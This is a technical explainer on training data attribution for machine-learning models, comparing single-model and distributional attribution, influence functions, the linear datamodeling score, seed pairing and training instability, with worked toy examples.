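# Distributional and single-model data attribution: explaining a training procedure or one trained model

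## Data attribution and the randomness of training

Data attribution traces a trained machine-learning model's behaviour back to the examples in its training data that influenced it. A model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. A training example is one item the model learns from, such as a labelled photograph or a passage of text. A loss function measures how badly the model does on an example. Training lowers the average loss by changing the weights in many small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples.

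Engineers use data attribution to find mislabelled or harmful examples and to choose better training sets. It is also relevant to judging what a data set is worth and whether an output traces back to copyrighted work. The mathematics comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning, and researchers have since applied it to language models with 52 billion weights.

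Training involves random choices, so one data set can give many different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models and studies how the data shape that distribution. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) examines how the data affected one particular trained model, which Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model data attribution.

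### Data weights and retraining

Both questions concern a counterfactual: what would have happened without this example? To write it down, Ilyas and Engstrom give each of the n training examples a data weight, which multiplies that example's loss during training. (Data weights are separate from the model's own weights.) A data weight of 1 means ordinary training, 0 means the example is absent, and 0.5 means it counts half. Let w be the list of all n data weights, and let s, the seed, stand for one fixed setting of every random choice in training. The training procedure turns w and s into a finished model. A measurement then turns the model into a single number, usually its loss on one test input. The whole chain is a function

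f(w, s) = the measurement on the model trained with data weights w and seed s.

The direct way to find the effect of an example is leave-one-out retraining: set its data weight to zero, train again and compare.

effect of example i = f(w without i, s) − f(w, s)

Throughout, an effect is the measurement without the data minus the measurement with it, as in this line. When the measurement is a loss, a positive effect means the example had been helping, since removing it made the model worse. Both terms use the same seed s because, with different seeds, the difference would mix the effect of the example with the effect of the seed.

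### Where the randomness comes from

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the usual sources of randomness in training. The initial weights are drawn at random, typically from a bell curve whose width depends on the size of the layer. The training program shuffles the examples, which determines the batches and their order. When training on images, it often also crops or flips each one at random, which is called data augmentation. Some networks also contain random operations, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

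A programmer can fix the random choices in initialisation, data order and augmentation by setting seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) gives each its own seed, so that one can vary while the others stay the same. If only the order seed changes, for example, the network sees the same augmented images in a different order. When all three seeds are fixed, repeated runs in those experiments produce the same network.

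Hardware also adds randomness, which no seed controls. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum over thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which it combines them can differ from run to run. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. Users can only switch this behaviour off, which reduced speed by about 15% in Summers and Dinneen's case. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with everything else fixed, runs on an ordinary processor matched exactly, while runs on a GPU diverged within 100 steps.

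A training run that repeats exactly on one machine may still come out differently on another. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out that the same seed number produces different random sequences on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, and that ordinary data loaders change the batch order when the number of parallel workers changes. They rewrote the arithmetic, the random-number generator and the data loader so that anyone can replay any step of their model's training bit for bit on different hardware. Most training code doesn't allow this, and *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the software library PyTorch, warns that identical seeds may give different results on a CPU and a GPU. So s has to include the order of the additions as well as the seed number, because according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs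 that differ only in effects this small end as meaningfully different models.

### The influence function

Leave-one-out retraining needs one training run per example, which is impractical for a large data set, so most attribution methods estimate its result. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) takes from recent work the lesson that the target should be distinguished from the approximation used to estimate it. The influence function, the classical approximation, shows why.

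Suppose the average training loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it. At that point the gradients of all the examples' losses (their slopes with respect to the model's weights) cancel out. Take away a little of example i and they no longer cancel, so the lowest point moves until they do. Treating the loss surface as a quadratic bowl gives the size of the move, and extending it in a straight line to full removal gives

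effect of example i ≈ (1/n) · ∇m(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

where θ is the final weights, m the measurement and ℓᵢ the loss on example i. Reading from the right:

- ∇ℓᵢ(θ) is the pull that example i still exerts on the finished model. An example that the model fits badly usually pulls hard, and one that it fits perfectly does not pull at all.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which records how steeply that loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points: where the surface is nearly flat, a small pull moves the weights a long way.
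- ∇m(θ) converts the movement of the weights into a change in the measurement.
- 1/n is there because each example makes up one n-th of the average loss.

The Hessian takes a lot of computation, but leaving it out can give misleading results. When Koh and Liang left it out for a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image was scored as helpful, although many were harmful.

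A model with one weight, θ, is small enough to check by hand. It predicts y as θx, and its loss on a point is half the squared error. The training points (x, y) are A = (1, 0), B = (1, 2) and C = (2, 5). The best θ is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 12/6 = 2. The Hessian of the average training loss is the average of x², which is also 2. The measurement is the loss on the test point (1, 3), which is 0.5 at θ = 2, with gradient −1.

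For C, the model predicts 4 where the true value is 5, so ∇ℓ is −2 × 1 = −2. The estimated change in θ is (1/3) × (1/2) × (−2) = −0.33, and multiplying this by the gradient of the measurement gives an estimated rise of 0.33 in the test loss. Refitting the line to A and B alone gives the true change. The slope falls from 2 to 1, and the test loss rises from 0.5 to 2.

| Point removed | Change in θ, estimated | Change in θ, actual | Change in test loss, estimated | Change in test loss, actual |
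|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.33 | +0.40 | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.33 | −1.00 | +0.33 | +1.50 |

The formula assigns A and C equal importance with opposite signs, but its estimate for C is badly off. C contributes 4 of the 6 units in the sum of the x², so removing it removes two thirds of the curvature, while the influence function still uses the old curvature. The single Newton step instead recomputes the Hessian without the removed point. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that this method is exact for least squares, and here it gives the correct value, −1. People rarely use it at scale because it needs a new inverse for every removal.

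Three points are an extreme case. When one weight is fit to thousands of similar points, no single point supplies much of the curvature, and the error nearly disappears. The error returns in models with many weights, where an example can be almost the only one that constrains some direction in weight space. Rubinstein and Hopkins report that influence functions often get the pattern of effects right but significantly underestimate their size, especially in high dimensions.

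### Which model?

The seed does not affect the result here. With a sensible step size, training ends at θ = 2 whether the slope starts at −10 or at 50, and in whatever order the points are taken. When the loss has a unique minimum and training reaches it, f(w, s) is the same for every s, so an attribution does not need to specify which seed's model it explains.

Deep networks do not have this property. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains that when a network has more weights than training examples, its training loss has many lowest points, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting weights and on how the optimizer moves from them. For a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent goes to the lowest point nearest its start.

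A linear model with two weights, which predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, shows the consequences. Only one training example involves these two inputs. It has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the answer 2, so any pair with a + b = 2 fits it perfectly. A run that starts from (a, b) = (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and a run that starts from (3, 1) ends at (2, 0). On a test input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 2. Without the training example, a and b stay at their starting values, so the predictions become 0 and 3.

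So the effect of the example on the prediction is −1 in one run and +1 in the other. If the two starts are equally likely, the average prediction is 1.5 with or without the example, but removing it triples the gap between the two models. Each of these is a reasonable answer to "what did this example do?", and one has to choose between them before choosing a method. Someone who knows the data but not the start can do no better than forecast 1.5 for the retrained model, and will be wrong by 1.5 either way. Ilyas and Engstrom call this part of the error irreducible, but it disappears once s is fixed.

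The influence function cannot measure the example's effect here. The gradient of the example's loss is zero at both finished models, since both fit it perfectly, and the Hessian has no inverse, because the loss is flat along the line a + b = 2. Practitioners handle the second problem by damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction, but any damped version of the formula still gives an effect of zero. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note two further problems with real networks in *Under the Influence*: their loss surfaces often curve downwards in some directions, and training seldom runs to convergence. One can still evaluate a damped formula at whatever weights training produced, but the result is local to those weights, a point that *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) makes about the classical method in general.

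### Scoring an attribution method

Since the assumptions fail in the cases people care about, an attribution method has to be judged by how well it predicts the effects of retraining. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and train a model on each. For every subset, they predict the change in the measurement by adding up the estimated effects of the examples left out. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results. It is 1 if the two put the subsets in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

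Suppose a method assigns removal effects of +0.4, −0.1, +0.2 and 0 to four training examples, and someone retrains four times, leaving out two examples each time. The retraining results below are invented.

| Examples left out | Predicted change | Rank | Actual change | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +0.3 | 3 | +0.15 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | +0.6 | 4 | +0.50 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.05 | 1 |
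| 3 and 4 | +0.2 | 2 | +0.25 | 3 |

The ranks differ by 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 2. For m subsets without ties, the rank correlation is 1 minus six times that sum divided by m(m² − 1), which for m = 4 gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough in practice, and they average the score over many test inputs.

The score depends only on the order of the estimates. In the three-point fit, the estimates for A, B and C rank the removals perfectly, though the estimate for C is less than a quarter of the true effect. The definition also treats the retrained model's output as a fixed number, a simplification that Park and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Anyone who computes the score for a real network has to decide which seeds to use for the retrained models.

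### Signs and names

Papers differ on the sign of a score. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, subtract in the order used here. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do the reverse, defining influence as the measurement with the example minus the measurement without it. Koh and Liang report the effect of giving an example slightly more weight, which also flips the sign. In Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), *MathaMAGICal*, a positive score means that removing a block of text lowers the loss, so the block is harmful. Park and colleagues mix conventions within one paper, describing their influence formula as the effect of up-weighting an example but printing it with the sign for down-weighting. It is worth checking one example whose effect is obvious before comparing scores from two sources.

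The term "influence function" refers to two different quantities. Koh and Liang, and Sindlinger and colleagues, use it for the inverse-Hessian formula, which uses only the final model weights. Ilyas and Engstrom use it for the derivative of f with respect to the data weights, taken through every step of the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) calls that derivative the metagradient and gives "exact influence function" as another name. Below, "influence function" means the inverse-Hessian formula, and "metagradient" means the derivative through training.

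The derivative through training and the inverse-Hessian formula agree, up to sign and scale, when training reaches a unique minimum, but they differ when training stops early. For example, if the three-point fit starts at θ = 0 and takes a single gradient step of size 0.25, the slope θ becomes 1. The derivative through that step implies that removing C changes θ by −0.83, which is exactly the change obtained by repeating the step without C. The inverse-Hessian formula, evaluated at θ = 1, gives −1.

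## Choosing which question to answer

Two attribution methods can rank the same training examples differently and both be correct. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, using an image classifier simple enough to have a unique minimum. The random seed therefore made no difference, and they could compute effects exactly, with no approximation error. They changed one part of the question at a time. The ranking changed when they gave examples extra weight instead of removing them, and when they measured the classifier's raw score for a class instead of its loss. The ranking for a single extra training step was almost unrelated to the ranking for re-optimising the whole model.

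Deep networks add another choice because the trained model depends on the random seed. "The effect of removing this data" may mean the effect on one trained model, on the average over many training runs, or on the whole range of models that training can produce.

### Three effects of one removal

Let R be the data to remove, whether that is one example or a thousand. With f(w, s) as before, the three effects are:

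run-specific effect = f(w without R, s) − f(w, s), for one particular seed s

mean effect = E[f(w without R, s)] − E[f(w, s)]

distributional effect = D(distribution of f(w without R, s), distribution of f(w, s))

Here E is the average over seeds, and D is any way of comparing two distributions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest the difference in means, the difference in variances and the Wasserstein distance, so the mean effect is one of several distributional effects. The Wasserstein distance between two equally long lists of losses is the root-mean-square gap between their entries once both lists are sorted and paired in order.

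Suppose an engineer trains with four seeds, once with a certain example and once without it, and records the loss on one test input.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with the example | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss without it | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Run-specific effect | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The example affects all four models, harming two and helping two. The average loss is 1.0 with or without it, so the mean effect is 0. But removing it raises the variance of the loss from 0 to 0.36, and the Wasserstein distance between the two loss distributions is 0.6. An engineer who looked only at the mean would wrongly conclude that the example does nothing, although it keeps the loss the same from run to run.

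Removing an example can also change individual models without changing the distribution. Suppose two seeds give losses of 0.4 and 1.6 with the example, and 1.6 and 0.4 without it. One model's loss rises by 1.2 and the other's falls by 1.2, but the distribution of losses is the same, so the distributional effect is 0 whatever D is.

The run-specific effects always average to the mean effect, and the average difference stays the same however the runs with the example are paired with the runs without it. But the spread of the differences depends on the pairing. In the swap, the same-seed differences are +1.2 and −1.2, while all four possible pairs give +1.2, 0, 0 and −1.2. If the example had no effect on either model, the same-seed differences would both be 0, but the four pairs would still give +1.2, 0, 0 and −1.2.

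In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treat an attribution as a random variable and compute its variance over every pairing of a model trained with the example and a model trained without it. Their variance therefore includes ordinary differences between models as well as differences in the example's effect. They chose this definition partly because fixing the original model still leaves open which retrained model to compare it with. Reusing the seed would determine the retrained model, but someone must first define what reusing the seed means.

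Some papers use "counterfactual" to mean something other than the run-specific effect. *GUDA* (2026) traces generated images to groups of training images, such as those in one artistic style. It states that its counterfactual compares models trained with and without a group, and is not a causal counterfactual about an individual unit.

### The part of the error that no method can remove

Suppose someone forecasts the measurement after retraining without knowing which seed the retraining will use. Write the forecast as f̂ and the actual result as f. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two terms:

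E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The first term is the reducible error, which is zero when the forecast equals the average result. The second is the irreducible error, the variance of the result over seeds. The cross term from expanding the square is zero because the deviations of f from its own average themselves average to zero.

In the four-seed example, the best forecast for a model trained without the training example is 1.0. It is off by 0.6 every time, so its expected squared error is 0.36. A forecast of 1.2 has an expected squared error of 0.36 + 0.2² = 0.40.

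The split treats the forecast as a fixed number, but the forecast usually comes from a trained model and so is noisy too. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) accounts for this by writing both the retrained model's output and the attribution score as an average plus noise. If the two noises are independent, the variance of the forecast adds a third term to the error. Averaging scores over an ensemble shrinks this term but doesn't change the variance of the retrained model's output.

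Ilyas and Engstrom describe the irreducible error as "fundamentally *unattributable* to data". That is true of where a particular run lands, but not of how widely the runs vary, which can depend on the data. In the four-seed example, the irreducible error is 0 with the training example and 0.36 without it, and a distributional method tries to predict that change.

### From one model to the average, but not back

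Ilyas and Engstrom also claim that single-model attribution is the harder problem. Averaging a perfect single-model method's predictions over seeds gives a perfect method for the mean, but a method may predict the mean perfectly without predicting any particular model.

The two toy examples illustrate this. In the first, a perfect single-model method predicts losses of 0.4, 1.6, 0.4 and 1.6 after removal. Their average is 1.0 and their variance is 0.36, so the predictions recover the change in spread as well as the mean. In the swap example, someone who knows only the two distributions can't tell whether removing the data changed each model's loss by 1.2 or changed neither, because the losses are 0.4 and 1.6 both with and without the data.

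The argument holds only with a perfect method and many seeds. With a single seed, the first example gives an effect of −0.6 or +0.6, both poor estimates of the average effect, 0. The average over k independent seeds is typically off by about 0.6/√k, so getting within 0.1 takes around 36 seeds, each requiring a separate training run and attribution.

Averaging also doesn't cancel an error that all the runs share. A method that reports half of every run-specific effect will report half of the mean effect too. In the four-seed example, a method that always reports 0 gets the mean exactly right but misses the effect on every model by 0.6. So when methods are imperfect, one that does better on one question won't necessarily do better on the other.

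### What stays fixed when data are removed

A run-specific effect compares two training runs that are the same except that one is missing some data. Reusing the seed doesn't determine what happens to the missing data's places in the batches, so the experimenter has to decide.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and predicts θ for every input. Its four training examples, in the order set by the seed, have the answers A = 8, B = 0, C = 4 and D = 8. Training starts at θ = 0 and goes through the batches {A, B} and {C, D} twice. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.5, so each step moves θ halfway to the batch's average answer. After the four steps, θ is 2, 4, 4 and then 5. We measure the final prediction and ask how A affected it.

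| What happens to A | Final prediction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Its place stays empty, and the batch still divides by 2 | 4.125 | −0.875 |
| Its place stays empty, and the batch divides by 1 | 3.75 | −1.25 |
| The others move up, making the batches {B, C} and {D} | 5.625 | +0.625 |
| Its place is empty in the first pass only, dividing by 2 | 4.75 | −0.25 |
| Its place is empty in the second pass only, dividing by 2 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

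Even the sign of the effect of removing A depends on the rule used. If the batches change, D ends up alone in the last one and has as much weight as B and C combined, which more than offsets the loss of A. If the divisor drops to 1, B's weight doubles. The other examples keep their original weights only if A's place is left empty and the divisor stays the same.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) adopted this rule in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. Their counterfactual run starts from the same weights, uses the same batches, drops the example wherever it occurs and still divides by the original batch size. Ilyas and Engstrom get the same result by setting the example's weight to zero inside fixed batches, and Nguyen and colleagues also remove an example by setting its weight in the loss to zero.

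Deleting a line from the data file and rerunning the training script with the same seed may produce a completely different data order, because the script shuffles a list that is one item shorter. Comparing the two runs then has the same fault as comparing runs with different seeds. This is a serious problem for measuring a run-specific effect but a minor one for a mean effect, which averages over orders.

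The single-pass rows in the table follow a third rule. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define an example's influence as the effect of removing it from one training step while leaving it in all the others. Two identical examples can then have different effects because they appear at different times in training, whereas the influence function always gives duplicates the same score. When they applied their estimation method to a language model with 410 million weights, influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch and then gradually higher towards the end. The effects at single steps need not add up to the effect of removing the example altogether. In the table they sum to −0.75, while removing the example from both passes gives −0.875. When training goes through the data only once, as it often does for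 large language models, each example occurs in one step, so removing it from that step is the same as removing it altogether.

Researchers can measure such an effect directly, at least for small language models. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million weights each, using eight seeds and four versions of the data. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch. Runs with the same seed were bitwise identical until that step and deterministic afterwards. The experiment therefore measures the effect of substituting a row, not removing one. To isolate the effect of a 194-token passage, they compared models whose replacement rows differed only in that passage.

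Fifty steps later, the models that had seen the passage predicted it better by about 0.04 nats (the unit of a language model's loss), for all eight seeds and both of the prose passages Speck and Shepard tested. By the end of training they could no longer detect a difference in loss, though for one passage the test could have missed an effect as large as 0.079 nats. The weights still differed, because replacing the row had moved them 44% as far as the distance between two models trained with different seeds. So even with everything else held fixed, whether that row "had an effect" on the finished model depends on whether we measure the model's loss on the passage or its weights.

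When a learner helps to produce its own training data, an attribution question must also specify whether a change to early data can affect the data collected later. A recommender system, for instance, learns from clicks on the items it chose to show. Had it not learned from an early click, it would have shown other items and collected other clicks. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes the effect of such a change when the recorded later data are replayed from its effect when the altered learner acts again and collects new data. The two effects can have opposite signs even in a two-round bandit, a problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward for its pick. The paper also proves that, in general, no amount of information from replays is enough to determine the effect when the learner acts again. If the learner keeps trying every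 option and the learning rate is small enough, the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

In reinforcement learning, the seed affects which data the learner collects as well as how it learns from them. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports three runs with identical settings but different seeds, in which the strength of a trained behaviour was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. It compared an attribution score that used only magnitude with one that used direction. Only the magnitude score beat chance on one seed, only the direction score did on another, and both did on the third.

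### Matching the question to the use

The run-specific effect is the one to estimate when a question is about one trained model, such as why a deployed model misread a scan or what a copyrighted work contributed to a particular product. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) criticise retraining-based scores because those scores are the same for every model that a training procedure produces.

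Nguyen and colleagues advise using attribution only for predictions that certain training data influence consistently across seeds. This is sensible for someone who plans to fix an error by retraining, but it is too strict as a general rule. It would exclude all four effects in the first toy example, even though each is a real effect in one model.

Choosing data for the next training run is different, because that run will have a new seed, and an example that harmed the last model may not harm the next one. For this reason, K and Søgaard (2021) argued in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* that decisions to remove data should rest on expected influence, not one model's scores. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report in a poster that, for pruning the training data of vision transformers (a type of image model), distributional influence worked better than influence with all the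 randomness fixed.

The mean may still be the wrong summary. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical suspect examples. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1% every time, while removing the second raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so the mean effects are equal. A team that can retrain only once is certain to gain 0.1% by removing the first, but will probably gain nothing by removing the second. A team that trains twenty models and keeps the best has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of gaining 1% by removing the second. Which example to remove therefore depends on how many models the team will train, and deciding requires the distribution of effects.

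Anyone who wants repeatable results needs to know how removing data changes the spread of predictions across training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a small regression problem in which removing one training point shifts the average prediction the most, while removing another shifts it only modestly but makes the predictions vary far more. A ranking by mean effect would miss the second point. They suggest using estimates of the change in spread to find data whose removal would make training more consistent. On a set of handwritten digits, they identified examples whose removal lowered the variance, and these differed from the examples that moved the mean.

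Machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, also has a distributional standard. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) explains that exact unlearning must produce a model with the same distribution as one retrained from scratch on the remaining data. A weaker version uses two numbers, ε and δ, to limit how well any test could tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. Both definitions apply to the whole model, so matching the distribution of one loss is not enough to meet them.

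Under this standard, a developer could sometimes satisfy the definition of exact unlearning by doing nothing, even though the data had changed the deployed model. Suppose that removing someone's data swapped the two seeds' models entirely, not just their losses. The distribution of models would then be the same with and without the data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem with judging unlearning by the finished weights. Different data sets can lead to the same model, so one could "unlearn" an example without altering the model. The paper concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that a developer can at most show an auditor which algorithm it used.

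### One model or the distribution?

Ilyas and Engstrom favor single-model attribution because users often want to know about the model they have, and a prediction about a newly trained model doesn't tell them that. Fixing the training run also removes the irreducible error, so a perfect answer is possible in principle.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply, in effect, that a data set determines only a distribution of models, so attribution should also explain the randomness in training. A method should then have to match only the distribution of retrained models, not the exact model. They therefore think that when earlier reports found influence functions failing to predict leave-one-out retraining, the poor correlation may have reflected noisy training rather than a bad method. Removing one example from a large data set shifts the distribution so slightly that the change takes many runs to detect.

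Ilyas and Engstrom have the stronger case on information alone, because run-specific effects over enough seeds determine the other two, and the swap example shows that the other two do not determine run-specific effects. But a developer who has trained a large model once has only one seed. The run-specific effect for that seed describes the existing model, under a stated rule for what stays fixed, and is a single draw from the effects that the next training run might show.

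How much the choice of question matters depends on how much the effects vary between seeds. If removing an example raises the loss by 0.2 for every seed, the run-specific effect and the mean effect are both 0.2, and the distribution of losses across seeds moves up by 0.2 without changing shape.

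## Measuring how much the seed matters

To find out how much effects vary between seeds, an engineer can train a few models with the data in question and a few without it, then compare the gap between the two groups with the spread within each. This small pilot should come before any attribution method, because it shows how many retrainings are needed to check an estimate.

### Running a pilot

The engineer first chooses the measurement, the data to remove, and how to handle the gaps this leaves in the batches. The engineer then trains twice with each of several seeds, once with the data and once without it. The losses below are invented.

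| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with the data | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Loss without the data | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Run-specific effect | +0.01 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

In four pairs of runs, each pair sharing a seed, removing the data raises the loss by 0.01 on average. The standard error is the typical distance between such an average and the average over all possible seeds. Treating the eight runs as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.038, nearly four times the effect. Using the four same-seed differences gives only 0.004, which makes the effect look real, though four seeds are too few to confirm it.

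*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends this kind of pairing for comparing two algorithms. Each source of randomness gets its own seed, and the seeds change from pair to pair but stay the same within each pair. The GPU's arithmetic also has to be deterministic. When Summers and Dinneen fixed every seed and left only the GPU library's randomness, their models disagreed on 10.5% of test images, compared with 10.7% when every source varied.

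One training run gives a measurement for every query, so a pilot can cover a thousand test inputs without extra training. But those measurements all share that run's noise, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* points out, so adding queries can't replace adding seeds. Several removals can also share one set of baseline runs. Testing 20 examples with 80 seeds then takes 1,680 runs instead of 3,200, but a baseline that is high by chance will lower all 20 estimated effects.

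The pilot must measure the same quantity that the attribution will explain. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their accuracy on the whole test set had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points, yet 36% of them classified one of the test images correctly and the rest did not. Steady overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the noise in a single query.

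### How many runs it takes

Let σ be the standard deviation of the measurement over seeds, k the number of runs in each arm (with and without the data), and ρ the correlation between the two results from the same seed. If both arms have the same spread, then

standard error of the mean effect = σ · √(2(1 − ρ)/k)

ρ is 0 when the seeds are unrelated. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, proves the general version, in which the two spreads may differ.

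Suppose σ is 0.05, the true effect is 0.005, and the engineer wants a standard error of half the effect, 0.0025. With unrelated seeds, the engineer needs k = 2 × 0.05² / 0.0025² = 800 runs per arm. A correlation of 0.9 cuts this to 80. The last column below assumes that the run-specific effects are normally distributed.

| Correlation between same-seed results | Runs per arm | Standard deviation of run-specific effects | Share of seeds where the effect has the opposite sign to the mean |
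|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0.071 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 0.050 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.022 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 8 | 0.007 | 24% |

Pairing reduces the number of training runs needed to measure an example's mean effect, but the remaining spread reflects real variation in that effect across models. With a correlation of 0.9 within pairs, 80 pairs can be enough to detect a mean effect of +0.005, even though the example has the opposite effect on 41% of models.

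Even with 800 runs per arm, the standard error is half the effect, so about half of such experiments will miss the effect at the usual 5% significance level. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 1,570 runs per arm, or 157 pairs of runs if the results within each pair have a correlation of 0.9. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, gives the general rule that the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the desired error, and that covering all n training examples requires n times as many models.

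Removing more data at once helps far more than adding runs. If ten examples each have an effect of 0.005 and the effects add up, removing all ten changes the loss by 0.05, and 8 runs per arm are enough to detect that change even without pairing. But the experiment then can't show how much each example contributed.

For a standard error of half the smallest effect that matters, the full experiment needs about 4(s/d)² pairs, where s is the standard deviation of the same-seed differences, estimated from a pilot, and d is the smallest effect that matters. A pilot with ten seeds typically misestimates s by about a quarter, so the estimated number of pairs could easily be off by half. The same repeated runs also give the noise-to-signal ratio, which is useful later for correcting the LDS.

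*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of simulated economies, finds that pairing reduces variance when results from the same seed are positively correlated and has no effect when they are unrelated. A negative correlation makes pairing increase the variance. In the earlier example where removing the data swapped the two seeds' losses, the correlation is −1 and pairing doubles the variance.

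### How small changes grow during training

Removing an example is a small change to a training run. Two runs that share a seed but differ by one example will stay correlated only if training does not amplify small changes, and several experiments have directly tested whether it does.

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice, keeping everything fixed except the last bit of one initial weight in the first layer. This is the smallest change a computer can represent in that weight, less than one part in a million. After one pass through the data, the two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. The difference grew to 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three.

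By the end of training, the models had similar accuracies again, but they still made different predictions. Across 100 runs that differed only in which weight was changed by one bit, pairs of finished models disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness varied. The spread of the test loss was also similar, at 0.0068 and 0.0072 respectively. With the same one-bit change, a linear classifier's loss had a spread of only about 0.0000001, but adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

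Jordan repeated the experiment with a different network, multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, while networks trained with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. The gap was wider in short training runs, where the rates were 7.0–7.5% and about 8.5%, respectively.

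These rates give a rough value for ρ. If altering one weight does not change how often each class is predicted across seeds, the correlation between same-seed predictions, pooled over the test set, is one minus the ratio of the two disagreement rates. This is 1 − 5.14/5.19, or about 0.01, for Jordan's long runs and between 0.12 and 0.18 for the short runs. At 0.01, pairing would reduce the 800 runs in the example to 792. The losses on particular queries may be more or less correlated than this, which is one more reason to run a pilot.

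The instability is weaker on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks classify almost perfectly. There, Summers and Dinneen's one-bit change produced 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.56% for all sources together. The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.46.

The effect of a change to the weights also depends on when in training it happens. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies, altered one slightly and finished training both on identical batches. They then measured the loss barrier, which is how far the training loss rises along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A high barrier means that the two runs ended in different valleys of the loss surface. Altering a single weight at the start was enough to produce a high barrier. The same alterations made just 0.5% of the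 way through training produced much lower barriers, and by the halfway point only very large alterations had any effect.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues report a similar change of regime in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025). In one of their networks, tiny changes led to a different valley of the loss only if they were made before about step 2,500.

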